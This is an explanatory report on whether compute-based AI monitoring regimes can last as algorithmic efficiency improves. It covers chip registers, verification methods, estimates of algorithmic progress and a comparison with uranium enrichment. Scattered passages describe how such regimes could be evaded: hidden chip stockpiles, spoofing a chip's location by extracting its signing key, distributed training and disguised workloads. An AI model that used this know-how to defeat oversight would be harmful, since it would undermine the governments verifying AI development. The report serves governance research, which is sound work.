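# Whether AI monitoring regimes can last as dangerous capability becomes cheaper

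## What AI monitoring counts and why the count goes out of date

An AI monitoring regime is a set of rules and checks that governments use to track who is building advanced AI systems and how large those systems are. Most designs rely on a single measure, compute, which means the processing that computer chips do and, by extension, the chips themselves. Inspectors would count chips, visit the buildings that house them and work out how much computation goes into each system. If the total passed an agreed limit, the developer would have to report the work, accept supervision or stop.

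Better methods and chips reduce the compute needed for a given ability each year, so a limit that covers every dangerous project when governments agree to it may miss some a few years later.

### Why compute became the thing to count

AI developers combine three technical inputs: data, algorithms (the methods by which a system learns) and compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for monitoring compute. People can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, and nobody can take back a method once it has been posted online. Chips are physical objects, so their owner can keep other people from using them, and two users cannot use the same processing power at once. Chips also have known speeds, so anyone who can count them can work out the most computation they can do.

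Very few firms can make the chips, too. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the large majority of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the American designer Nvidia held over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics chips (GPUs), the kind that AI developers use. They estimated that high-end AI chips made up roughly one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so a regime could exclude phones and laptops.

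Engineers measure compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training adjusts a system's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) using large amounts of data. Inference is running the finished system to answer questions or carry out tasks. A training compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a training run triggers a duty or prohibition. The European Union's AI Act, for example, puts extra obligations on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

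That is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. If all eight billion people alive did one sum every second, they would need about 40 million years. A single H100, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit in this field, would need about a thousand years, assuming, as Sastry and colleagues do, that it runs at 30% of its peak speed. A developer who wants the result in three months therefore needs more than 4,000 of them, plus enough power and cooling to run them. Sastry and colleagues describe a 20,000-chip machine that draws more than 25 megawatts. Sites like that are hard to hide, though Sastry and colleagues concede that a determined state might put one underground or inside another industrial plant.

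Running a model takes far less hardware than training one. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs as the scale for training a leading model, and a cluster of only a few GPUs for running it. Most proposals try to stop a dangerous system at the training stage because, once it exists, the hardware needed to run it is too small and too common to watch.

The count is still only a proxy for danger. It works best for general-purpose models, whose abilities have tended to grow with the compute used to train them, and badly for specialised ones. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took under 10^23 FLOP, about a hundredth of what Sastry and colleagues attribute to models like GPT-4. They also cite researchers who removed the safety training from one of Meta's downloadable models with a single GPU and $200, and a chip register would not detect either project.

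### The parts of a regime and how ready they are

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists a verifier's tasks in rough order: find the chips, set aside the sites too small to matter, and confirm that the remaining sites are not carrying out a prohibited run. Scher and Thiergart wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley that also employs Barnett. The most systematic survey of readiness is *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which grades 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative".

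A **chip register** would give each AI chip an identity at the factory and track it through sale, installation and scrapping. Ansari rates this as near-term, partly because fewer than two dozen plants made advanced chips in 2023. Chips already sold are harder to register, especially those smuggled without paperwork. One remedy is to check a chip's location remotely. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost under $1 million over several years. Scher and Thiergart note that the weak point is the secret key with which the chip signs its reply, because anyone who extracts the key can make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

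Under one form of monitoring, data centre owners would declare where their chips are and how many they have. The United States tried a version of this with an executive order of October 2023, which required companies to report very large clusters until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari concludes that reporting is administratively workable, but that nobody has tested its accuracy against a company that wants to cheat. The European threshold also relies on developers' own figures because, according to Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, no technical means of verifying a training run yet exists.

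Inspectors can count chips, install cameras and come back unannounced. Both surveys treat this as possible today, and arms control has a long history of inspections. But inspections take a lot of labour and leave gaps between visits. Inspectors also learn almost nothing about what a computer is calculating by standing next to it.

**Checks on what the chips are running.** Most of the unsolved engineering is in these checks. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which the site logs the work of every chip, the verifier confirms as much of the log as possible, and the site then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a prohibited run. A site with 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours in ninety days, and a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 9.4 million (again at 30% of peak speed). To rule out such a run, the verifier has to account for at least 57% of the site's chip-hours. If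 ten such sites can pool their spare hours on one training run, the figure rises to about 96%.

There are several ideas for confirming the log:

- Software can guess from power use and network traffic whether chips are training a model. Ansari reports 95% accuracy in cooperative settings, and no systematic test against operators who disguise their work.
- A site could keep its chips in small groups (128, in Scher and Thiergart's example) with thin connections between them, enough to send out text but too little to train one model across many groups.
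- Meters inside the chip could count FLOP directly. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years of development, then another four years before enough of the new chips are in use.
- The verifier could repeat a sample of the declared work and compare results. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes taps on the site's network cables, with each side bringing its own computers for the repeat and cross-checking the other's answer.

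*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) develops part of that last idea in more detail. The taps record a short mathematical fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves the site, and an auditor can later demand the original data and check it against the fingerprint. These are designs, not working systems, but research is under way. The *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), which FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety hosted in May, drew over 100 researchers and engineers to questions of this kind.

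Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. Scher and Thiergart accept that most of the mechanisms on their list need years of research, but they are more hopeful because access can substitute for technology. If a government lets inspectors see the code and the machines, there is less need for tamper-proof meters. Barnett adds a last resort, which is to switch the chips off and let the other side confirm that they have no power. That would work with today's tools, but the chips could no longer do anything useful. How ready verification is therefore depends a good deal on how much intrusion governments would accept, which is not a question engineers can settle.

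No binding international regime for monitoring AI is in force at the end of 2026. In September President Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The channel had not started operating by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) That accord commits the United States and nine partners to work together against theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. It might make chips easier to trace, but it does not include China or limit anyone's AI training. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, the main AI result was an understanding that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI, according to The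 Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Neither government announced a chip register, an inspection or a limit on training.

### Three conditions, all of them weakening

Sastry and colleagues name three conditions under which such a regime, if governments built it, would work well: a given level of ability takes a large amount of compute, each unit of compute is expensive, and using a large amount requires a large data centre. They say long-run trends are weakening all three. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods or data, reduces the FLOP needed for a given ability. Chips deliver more FLOP per dollar, doubling every two to two and a half years in the figures they cite. Work on distributed training (training one model on chips at several separate sites) could let a group of modest buildings replace one conspicuous data centre.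 Each year, they write, a given level of performance becomes "somewhat less governable".

Greater efficiency also helps the richest developers, so as long as more compute keeps producing more capable systems, the most capable one at any moment will probably come from a handful of companies that regulators can find. Monitoring those companies works well if the danger comes from the most capable systems, but poorly if it begins at a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to guide an amateur through making a pathogen. That level gets cheaper to reach as the frontier advances.

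Regulators could keep lowering the threshold as dangerous capability requires less computing power, and Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing it at least yearly. But each reduction brings more and smaller sites under supervision. This eventually conflicts with their other recommendation, to leave small-scale computing alone to protect privacy and ordinary business.

### Which losses governments could reverse

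In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett examines what could take away the option of restraint before governments decide to use it. The regime he considers would ban training above a threshold, gather all but the smallest groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that would undermine the threshold. He lists 15 ways this regime could become unworkable, sorts them into four groups, and rates how hard each would be to undo.

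| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware governance failures | – | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production | Cheating on chip monitoring |
| Erosion of the training threshold | Continued algorithmic progress; new paradigms and inference scaling | Distributed training; failure of research restrictions | – |
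| Catastrophically dangerous models | Development; public release; release of AI that operates autonomously | – | – |
| Political feasibility | – | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | Influence of AI companies; states refusing verification; weak deterrence and enforcement |

Inference scaling, in the second row, means getting more ability out of a finished model by letting it run for longer on each problem.

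Each of the five entries in the left-hand column involves information or software that can copy itself. A government can buy back chips or reopen talks with a rival, but it cannot make researchers forget a method. It also cannot prove to other states that it has deleted a model, because training leaves copies of the weights on many chips, and the weights of the largest downloadable models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

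He also marks which pathways lead to others. Eight of the other fourteen can lead directly to the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, which he defines broadly enough to include a system that could substantially help build a more dangerous one. Once such a model exists, monitoring has to cover inference as well as training, and therefore clusters of a few GPUs.

The ratings are Barnett's judgement, not measurements, and the regime he tests comes from his own institute. Some ratings are debatable. For example, he rates distributed training "difficult" although it too relies largely on published methods, perhaps because limits on the size and memory of unmonitored clusters could still contain it. But the pattern in the table doesn't depend on any one entry. The technical losses are mostly lasting, while a change of mind could remove three of the five political obstacles. A government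 that waits for the politics to improve may lose the technical means in the meantime.

### A formula for the lifetime of a regime

Simple algebra turns this into a number of years. Four quantities matter.

- D is the compute, in FLOP, that training a dangerous system would take today.
- M is the largest training run, also in FLOP, that somebody could carry out today without the monitors noticing.
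- g is the yearly factor of algorithmic progress. If g is 3, the same ability takes a third of the compute after one year and a ninth after two.
- h is the yearly factor by which M grows, as hidden chips become faster or more numerous and as distributed training improves.

M is easiest to picture as a stockpile of chips. A thousand unregistered H100s running for a year at 30% of peak speed supply just under 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, while drawing a little over a megawatt.

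After t years the dangerous system needs D/g^t, and the largest hidden run has grown to M × h^t. The regime fails at the moment when these are equal. Setting D/g^t = M × h^t gives (gh)^t = D/M, and taking logarithms of both sides gives the lifetime T:

T = ln(D/M) / ln(gh)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, D/M is the initial safety margin, and gh is the factor by which the margin shrinks each year. The table lists T for some illustrative values.

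| Margin today (D/M) | gh = 2 | gh = 5 | gh = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 years | 1.4 years | 0.8 years |
| 1,000 | 10.0 years | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 100,000 | 16.6 years | 7.2 years | 3.8 years |

For a given gh, better detection adds a fixed amount of time to a regime's lifetime. If inspectors shrink the largest possible hidden run tenfold, they gain 3.3 years when gh is 2, and less than ten months when gh is 20. Slower progress multiplies the whole lifetime, so lowering gh from 20 to 5 nearly doubles T whatever the margin. This is the case for including research restrictions in an agreement, even though they would be unpopular, because counting chips does not reduce g. The published estimates of g that Barnett cites range from 3 to 60. If M did not grow (h = 1), a regime that would last ten years at the lowest estimate would last about 2.7 years at the highest. If gh fell to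 1, the margin would stop shrinking and T would have no limit.

Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip meters would take five and a half to eight years to develop and spread. With a margin of 1,000 and gh at 5, the regime would run out before the meters were in place.

The formula treats g and h as constant, though there is no particular reason they should be. It gives the date when a hidden dangerous training run becomes possible, but a state or company might not attempt one until years later, or a whistleblower might expose it. The formula also covers only training, so the theft of a finished model could end the regime at any time, regardless of T.

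The larger problem is that nobody knows D. Developers cannot tell what a system will be able to do until they have trained it, and Barnett argues that the field has no reliable way to recognise a point of no return in advance. An error of a factor of 100 in D changes T by almost three years when gh is 5. If D is already smaller than M, T is negative and the regime is too late from the start. Barnett advises acting early and keeping the option open, which is sensible given this uncertainty but does not by itself lengthen T.

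Designers of a monitoring regime therefore need to ask both how long monitoring can stay workable and what has to be in place when it stops working. The answer to the first question depends on evidence about g, h and M and on how far an agreement can limit them. Candidates for the second include defences strong enough to cope when many people have dangerous systems, or safer AI built in the time gained, perhaps using systems limited to bounded tasks. Without an answer to the second question, the regime only postpones the danger, and its designers cannot calculate for how many years.

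## How fast the compute for a given capability falls

Researchers have tried harder to measure g, the yearly factor of algorithmic progress, than any of the other three quantities in the lifetime formula. Their central estimates still range from about 3 to about 60.

Measuring g is difficult. The basic method is to choose a level of ability, find the first model that reached it, and calculate how much less compute later models needed to do the same. This requires each model's training compute, test score and release date, but developers often keep the compute figure secret. Few of the tests, known as benchmarks, can compare models over a long period, because the best models score close to full marks within a year or two. Researchers fill these gaps with statistical assumptions, and their results depend heavily on which ones they choose.

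### Three estimates

The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which covers 2012 to 2023. Its yardstick is loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. The starting point is a known scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/S^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, S the amount of training text and E the error that no model can get below. The other letters are constants. To capture progress, the paper replaces N and S with "effective" values that grow over time, N × e^(at) and S × e^(bt), where t is in years. A later model can then reach the same loss with fewer parameters and less text. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × S, so the compute required falls by a factor of e^(a+b) each year. In the fit, it halved about every eight months, which is a factor of about 2.8 a year and is rounded to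 3.

This figure is best read as a record of past progress. It covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of text, and leaves out the post-training that turns it into a useful assistant. It also assumes that all laboratories are equally skilled at any given date. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written later by one of the researchers behind the figure for Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps databases of AI models, calls that assumption "clearly false". It reports an argument by Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. With newer data, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 64 times a year.

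Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round the problem of worn-out tests by joining 38 of them together. They took 1,324 scores from 179 models, then gave every model one number for ability and every benchmark one number for difficulty, choosing the numbers that best reproduced the scores. This lets them compare models that have no benchmark in common. They then fitted

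C = k ln F + b

where C is ability, F is training compute in FLOP and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The constant k sets how much ability extra compute buys. To estimate it they used three families of Meta's Llama models. Within a family the recipe stays the same and the compute changes. The average k was 0.168, and among the leading models b rose by 0.297 a year. Compute for a fixed ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

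Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, the result is sensitive to its value, which rests on only twelve models. If b rises at the same rate, a k of 0.20 (the Llama 2 value) means the compute needed falls by a factor of a little over 4 each year, and a k of 0.12 (Llama 3.1) means a factor of about 12. When Ho and colleagues repeat the calculation for each model family, the central estimates range from 4 to 20, and the confidence intervals extend from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50. Estimating k from every model with a known compute figure lowers the result to 2.7, though they expect this method to give too low a figure.

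*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Aaron Scher, MIRI, 2025) gives the highest estimates. Scher does little modelling. He measures capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores on the index, he lists the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model, and fits a line through them to estimate how fast the required compute falls. For models released between 2023 and 2025, the median estimate was a 16-fold fall per year, or a halving every 2.9 months. A weighted average, with weights Scher chose himself, was 57-fold per year, or a halving every two months.

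For example, the Chinese company Alibaba used about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train Qwen2.5-72B. Seven and a half months later it released Qwen3-30B-A3B, which beat the older model with an eleventh of the training compute. But the newer model is a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. It produced about seven times as much text on the index's tests, and the compute needed to run it offset part of the saving in training.

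The weakness of Scher's method is that its individual slopes range from a 2-fold to an approximately 30,000-fold fall in compute per year. The steepest slope starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week after its release, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same band of scores with far less compute, and Scher himself points out that algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week. Ho and colleagues tried nearly the same method in an appendix, found yearly falls from 2-fold to 400-fold with a median of about 10-fold, and called the method quite unreliable. Scher replies that their preferred method depends on far fewer models than his.

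One critic suspected that the result was high because it included Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, which both used compute wastefully. When Scher removed them, the median stayed at 16 and the average fell to 44. The critic withdrew that objection but kept others. The two gave similar forecasts when asked, in effect, how little compute would match the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp a year after its release. Scher said a twentieth of the original compute, and the critic said about a thirteenth.

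### Why the estimates disagree

Scher and the earlier researchers were partly answering different questions. Frontier progress is how much further better algorithms take the leading developers with a given amount of compute. Measuring it properly requires a counterfactual, such as how well the methods of 2012 would have worked with the compute of 2023, and nobody ran that experiment. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed to match a level of ability falls after somebody first reaches it. Catching up is easier because the first developer may have used more compute than it needed, and others know from its success that the goal is reachable.

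They can also distill the leader's model, which means training a smaller model on its outputs. An early example of distillation, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's ability for about 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher, as training estimates usually do. The data do not show that distillation explains the whole gap between 6 and 60. Ho and colleagues left known distilled models out of their main estimate, and including them changed the estimate from 6 to 5. This is weak evidence either way, because developers seldom disclose which models they distilled.

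The choice of benchmark also affects the estimate. Scher's index leans towards tasks in which a model operates software tools, which hardly anyone trained models to do in 2023, so older models look worse than they did at the time. Developers also train with popular benchmarks in mind, and test questions leak into training data. The estimate also depends on the level of performance chosen, as Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* shows for image recognition. Early models could have reached an easy threshold with more compute, so better algorithms seem to matter little there. They might have needed absurd amounts of compute to reach a hard threshold, so algorithms seem to explain almost all the progress. For a monitoring regime, the relevant level is the one at which a capability becomes dangerous, and an average of benchmarks doesn't measure progress at that particular level.

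Better training data probably accounts for much of the fall in compute. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, would differ by a factor of about a million, but their designs are not that different. Epoch AI's post suggests that most of the improvement came from replacing raw web pages with filtered and machine-written text aimed at the tasks developers want. It cautions that this may not fully explain the numbers, since some studies that tried to exclude models trained on such data still found fast progress. If this explanation is right, restrictions on research would have to cover the people who prepare training data as well as the people who design models. A covert project could also steal an entire dataset.

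His own best guess, with post-training included, is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Scher's is 20, with a range from 2 to 200. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three lower estimates that agree closely: the old figure of a halving every eight months, or about 2.8 times a year; a guess of about 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic; and an estimate of 3 times a year. But the last is based on the cost of running open models, which is a different quantity.

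The right rate for the lifetime formula depends on whether anyone, including a licensed company under supervision, has already built the dangerous system. If someone has, a hidden project has a known target and perhaps a teacher model to distill from, so it would be prudent to assume a rate between 16 and 60. If no one has, a slower rate is more plausible, because distillation reduces the compute needed for existing abilities but doesn't take the student beyond its teacher. A regime that lets supervised companies build ever more capable systems may therefore speed up the fall in compute that limits how long the regime can last.

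### Gains that appear only at large scale

Each of the three estimates applies a single rate to models of very different sizes. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the rate might be faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, and that they lacked the data to check.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, divide improvements into compute-independent ones, which help at any size, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large models. From published results, they estimate that the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, cut compute by a factor of 20 to 50. Mixture of experts, in which only part of the model works on each piece of text, cut it by a factor of 7 to 11. They class both as compute-dependent. The compute-independent advances they studied had smaller effects. For example, a better way of encoding word order cut compute by a factor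 of 1.7.

They also trained some small models, of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Two compute-dependent techniques made the smaller model much less efficient and the larger one only slightly less efficient. This fits the prediction that such techniques do better at larger scale, but neither improved efficiency at either size. Three compute-independent techniques together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.5 in the smaller model and only 1.8 in the larger, although compute-independent savings should be similar at both sizes. The experiment supports the modest conclusion that researchers with only small machines can still find improvements, so limits on hardware alone will not stop progress.

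Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain in compute efficiency between 2012 and 2023 implied by *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They took a small modern Transformer, undid its improvements one at a time and measured how much extra compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements were worth less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the individual gains gives 21.7, but the measured combined gain was 7.9. Including published estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens brings the total to about 76.

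To look for the rest, they trained Transformers and LSTMs (the design that Transformers replaced) at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold at a loose loss target to 29-fold at a strict one. They then extended the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the compute budgets of 2023. At that scale, moving from LSTMs to early Transformers cuts the compute needed 352-fold, and a better balance between model size and training data multiplies that reduction by 3.7. Smaller improvements bring the total to 3,360-fold, or about 2.1 times a year. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total, measured on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress might have cut the compute needed only 20-fold, or about 1.35 times a year, which is slower than chips improved.

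The slow rate that Gundlach and colleagues give for small scales applies to hobbyists at most, so it offers a monitoring regime little reassurance about hidden clusters, even though those clusters are small. At 30% of its peak speed, a single H100 performs 10^16 FLOP in about half a minute. A thousand unregistered H100s would reach 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in roughly twelve hours. A covert project with a warehouse of chips is already far above the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues expect the large gains.

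Scale-dependence could still help in another way, because future improvements might pay off only in training runs too big to hide. A limit on compute might also keep researchers from running the large experiments that would reveal such improvements, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that regulatory limits could slow algorithmic progress for this reason. In that case g would fall once the regime began, and a formula that holds g constant would understate the regime's lifetime.

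The evidence for all this is thin. The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the figure for 2023 depends on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, and their account ends before reasoning models appeared. They also acknowledge that better tuning might have made the LSTMs scale better. Epoch AI also notes that models had recently improved over a year in which training compute grew little. Scale-dependence explains this poorly, and better data seems a more likely cause.

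### What the rates do to a regime's lifetime

The table applies the lifetime formula to an illustrative margin of 1,000. Each column uses a different value of h, the yearly growth of the largest hidden run.

| Algorithmic progress per year (g) | h = 1 | h = 1.4 | h = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.3 years | 4.8 years | 3.9 years |
| 6 | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 2.8 years |
| 10 | 3.0 years | 2.6 years | 2.3 years |
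| 16 | 2.5 years | 2.2 years | 2.0 years |
| 60 | 1.7 years | 1.6 years | 1.4 years |

With h = 1, the hidden project keeps its existing chips and gets no others. In the middle column, it benefits from better chips, whose computing per dollar doubles every two years, a factor of 1.4 a year. In the last column, the number of hidden chips also grows by about 40% a year.

Chip controls add the most time when algorithms are improving slowly. Cutting h from 2 to 1, which would take a great deal of policing, would add almost two and a half years if algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year, but only three months if they improve by a factor of 60.

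Barnett's view is more pessimistic than the table's estimates. He thinks restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need some restrictions on research. The formula gives a roughly similar duration if the margin is 10 instead of 1,000. With h = 1, the regime would then last ten months if the required compute falls 16-fold a year, and seven months if it falls 60-fold.

Algorithmic progress may also speed up. Ho and colleagues found that the ability of leading models began to rise almost twice as fast around April 2024, although it isn't clear from their data how much of that came from algorithms. AI systems that take over AI research could cause a much larger jump. According to Epoch AI's post, this is unlikely because a shortage of compute would probably hold such systems back, but there is still something like a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of progress in a single year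 once AI research is automated. At that rate, a thousandfold margin would last about seven months.

### Who reaches a dangerous capability first

The formula treats a regime as over once a hidden project can train a dangerous system. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) suggest more hopefully, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, that a much richer developer will probably have trained one first.

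Their model has two steps. An investment of i dollars buys an amount of compute, f_h(i), and that compute produces a level of performance:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Over time, better chips provide more computation per dollar, and better algorithms get more performance from the same computation. As a result, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it (the access effect). Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A given budget also buys higher performance each year, which keeps the big spenders ahead (the performance effect).

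A small example shows both effects. Suppose that better chips and algorithms together make each dollar ten times more effective every year, and that performance rises by one point for every tenfold increase in effective spending. A company spends $1 billion on a training run, an institute spends $10 million, and a criminal group spends $100,000.

| Developer | Year 0 | Year 2 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
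| Company | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| Institute | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Criminal group | 5 | 7 | 9 |

Suppose a model must reach level 9 to guide an amateur through a serious attack. The company reaches that level immediately, the institute after two years and the group after four. The company's lead over the group never shrinks, but by year 4 all three have the dangerous capability.

Pilz and colleagues conclude that large investors will most likely meet dangerous capabilities first, and that governments should therefore watch them closely. In the example, doing so gives four years' notice before the criminal group reaches the same capability. In general, the notice in years is ln(R)/ln(e), where R is the ratio of the two budgets and e is the yearly improvement factor per dollar. With R at 10,000, the notice is over six years if algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.4-fold, and about two years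 if algorithms improve 60-fold instead. The notice is longer if the leaders raise their spending or keep their methods secret, but it disappears if they publish the model's weights or somebody steals them.

Advance notice is valuable only if the company tests its model for the dangerous capability and tells the government what it finds, and the government has some way to respond. For cyberattacks, an obvious response is for the company to use its stronger model to find and repair software flaws before attackers exploit them with weaker models. Supervising the large developers makes sense here, even though the access effect guarantees that the capability will spread.

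Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that in some fields, such as biotechnology, attack may be so much easier than defence that a better model does not protect anyone. A group that can release a dangerous pathogen at level 9 does not need to outperform a company at level 13. Pilz and colleagues advise governments to prepare early to restrict the spread of such capabilities, and the company's lead does not help with that.

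A strict limit on training also changes who reaches a dangerous capability first. Suppose an agreement holds the company at level 8, safely below the dangerous level, by continuing to lower the permitted compute. If the institute cheats undetected, it still reaches level 9 in year 2. It is then the first to have the dangerous capability, and no supervised developer has given a warning. A regime that supervises the largest developers without stopping them would preserve the warning, but it would also let them build the system that everyone else can copy at the catch-up rate.

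## Uranium enrichment: a monitoring regime weakened by smaller plants

Governments have already had to monitor a dangerous technology while the equipment for it shrank. Mined uranium cannot be used in a bomb until a plant enriches it by raising its share of the isotope uranium-235. The same kind of plant can produce slightly enriched uranium, which fuels most nuclear power stations, or highly enriched uranium, which can fuel a weapon.

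### From diffusion plants to centrifuges

The first large American enrichment plants used gaseous diffusion and were too big to hide. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes a description by R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, of the wartime plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which had 44 acres under one roof and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. A government history from OSTI, the US energy department's document service, gives the area as about 60 acres. In 1973 Physics Today put the power needs of all the American diffusion plants at 6,000 megawatts, enough for the state of Minnesota.

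The gas centrifuge does the same job in far less space. Kemp writes that a centrifuge plant able to supply one bomb a year would fit in a high-school cafeteria. In a 1960 study for the US Atomic Energy Commission, the contractor Union Carbide compared the power needs of the two methods. The National Security Archive (2012) published the study after it was declassified. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) gives the power used per square metre.

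| | Gaseous diffusion | Gas centrifuge |
|---|---|---|
| Floor space | 44 acres (Oak Ridge) | A high-school cafeteria |
| Power for one plant | Hundreds, perhaps thousands, of megawatts | About 4 megawatts |
| Power per square metre | 10,000 watts | 160 watts |

The top two rows exaggerate the centrifuge's advantage because they compare huge diffusion plants with small centrifuge plants. The last row is a fairer comparison, with a difference of about sixtyfold. Wood and colleagues liken a centrifuge plant's 160 watts per square metre to that of an average food services facility, so infrared cameras cannot pick out the plant by its heat. A three-month training run at the European Union's AI threshold would also need roughly four megawatts.

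As early as 1960, John McCone, chair of the US Atomic Energy Commission, warned that a centrifuge plant could be "simply housed" and would show few outward signs. The United States first responded by classifying its centrifuge research and persuading the other Western programmes to do the same. But it had already published most of the basic information, according to a chapter by Kemp in Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), and within a decade nine countries had successful programmes.

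Union Carbide's revised 1964 study estimated that an advanced industrial country would need eight years to build a centrifuge plant on its own, and five if it knew something of the American work. For less industrialized countries, the estimates were nine years and seven. If these estimates were right, tighter secrecy might have delayed a plant by two or three years. Research restrictions in an AI agreement might also gain time, but they could not withdraw methods already published.

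### Kemp's case against relying on supply controls

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly every state can now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or any equipment that export controls could block. Many policymakers had assumed that most countries would have to import centrifuge technology, and that export controls could therefore stop them.

In his chapter in Sokolski's volume, Kemp counts 20 countries that acquired centrifuges. Of these, 17 began with simple machines that export controls do not effectively cover, and 14 developed them to a standard suitable for weapons without foreign assistance. Groups of 10 to 20 engineers built prototypes in a year or two. Kemp attributes this to the countries' own engineering, which improved while the technology stayed the same. In AI, the technology itself is also getting cheaper.

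Kemp thinks people exaggerate the importance of A. Q. Khan, a metallurgist who copied centrifuge designs while working in the Netherlands in the 1970s. Khan took the designs to Pakistan and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But Pakistan, Iran and Libya all had centrifuge programmes before they received outside help, and Khan's designs were incomplete and hard to build, so they probably slowed Pakistan down. In Kemp's view, only South Africa and Iraq received foreign help that was sound and early enough to speed up their programmes, and it came from German engineers.

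Buying from Khan also exposed the buyer, because intelligence agencies were watching him. A state that develops its own machines has no supplier who could expose it. Kemp therefore expects that closing the black market could push future programmes towards domestic development, which is harder to detect. A register of AI chips would similarly miss a project that relies on old chips and better algorithms, because such a project makes no purchases to trace.

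Kemp would keep controls. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he thinks they still help against more advanced centrifuges and other routes to a bomb. They can also add to the difficulties of a government that is bad at running research, as in Libya and Iraq. But he wants policy to concentrate on why states seek nuclear weapons. In MIT News' *3 Questions* interview, he recommends reducing the security threats that states face and making nuclear weapons a source of shame instead of prestige. He also notes that most countries with centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, stopped short of building weapons.

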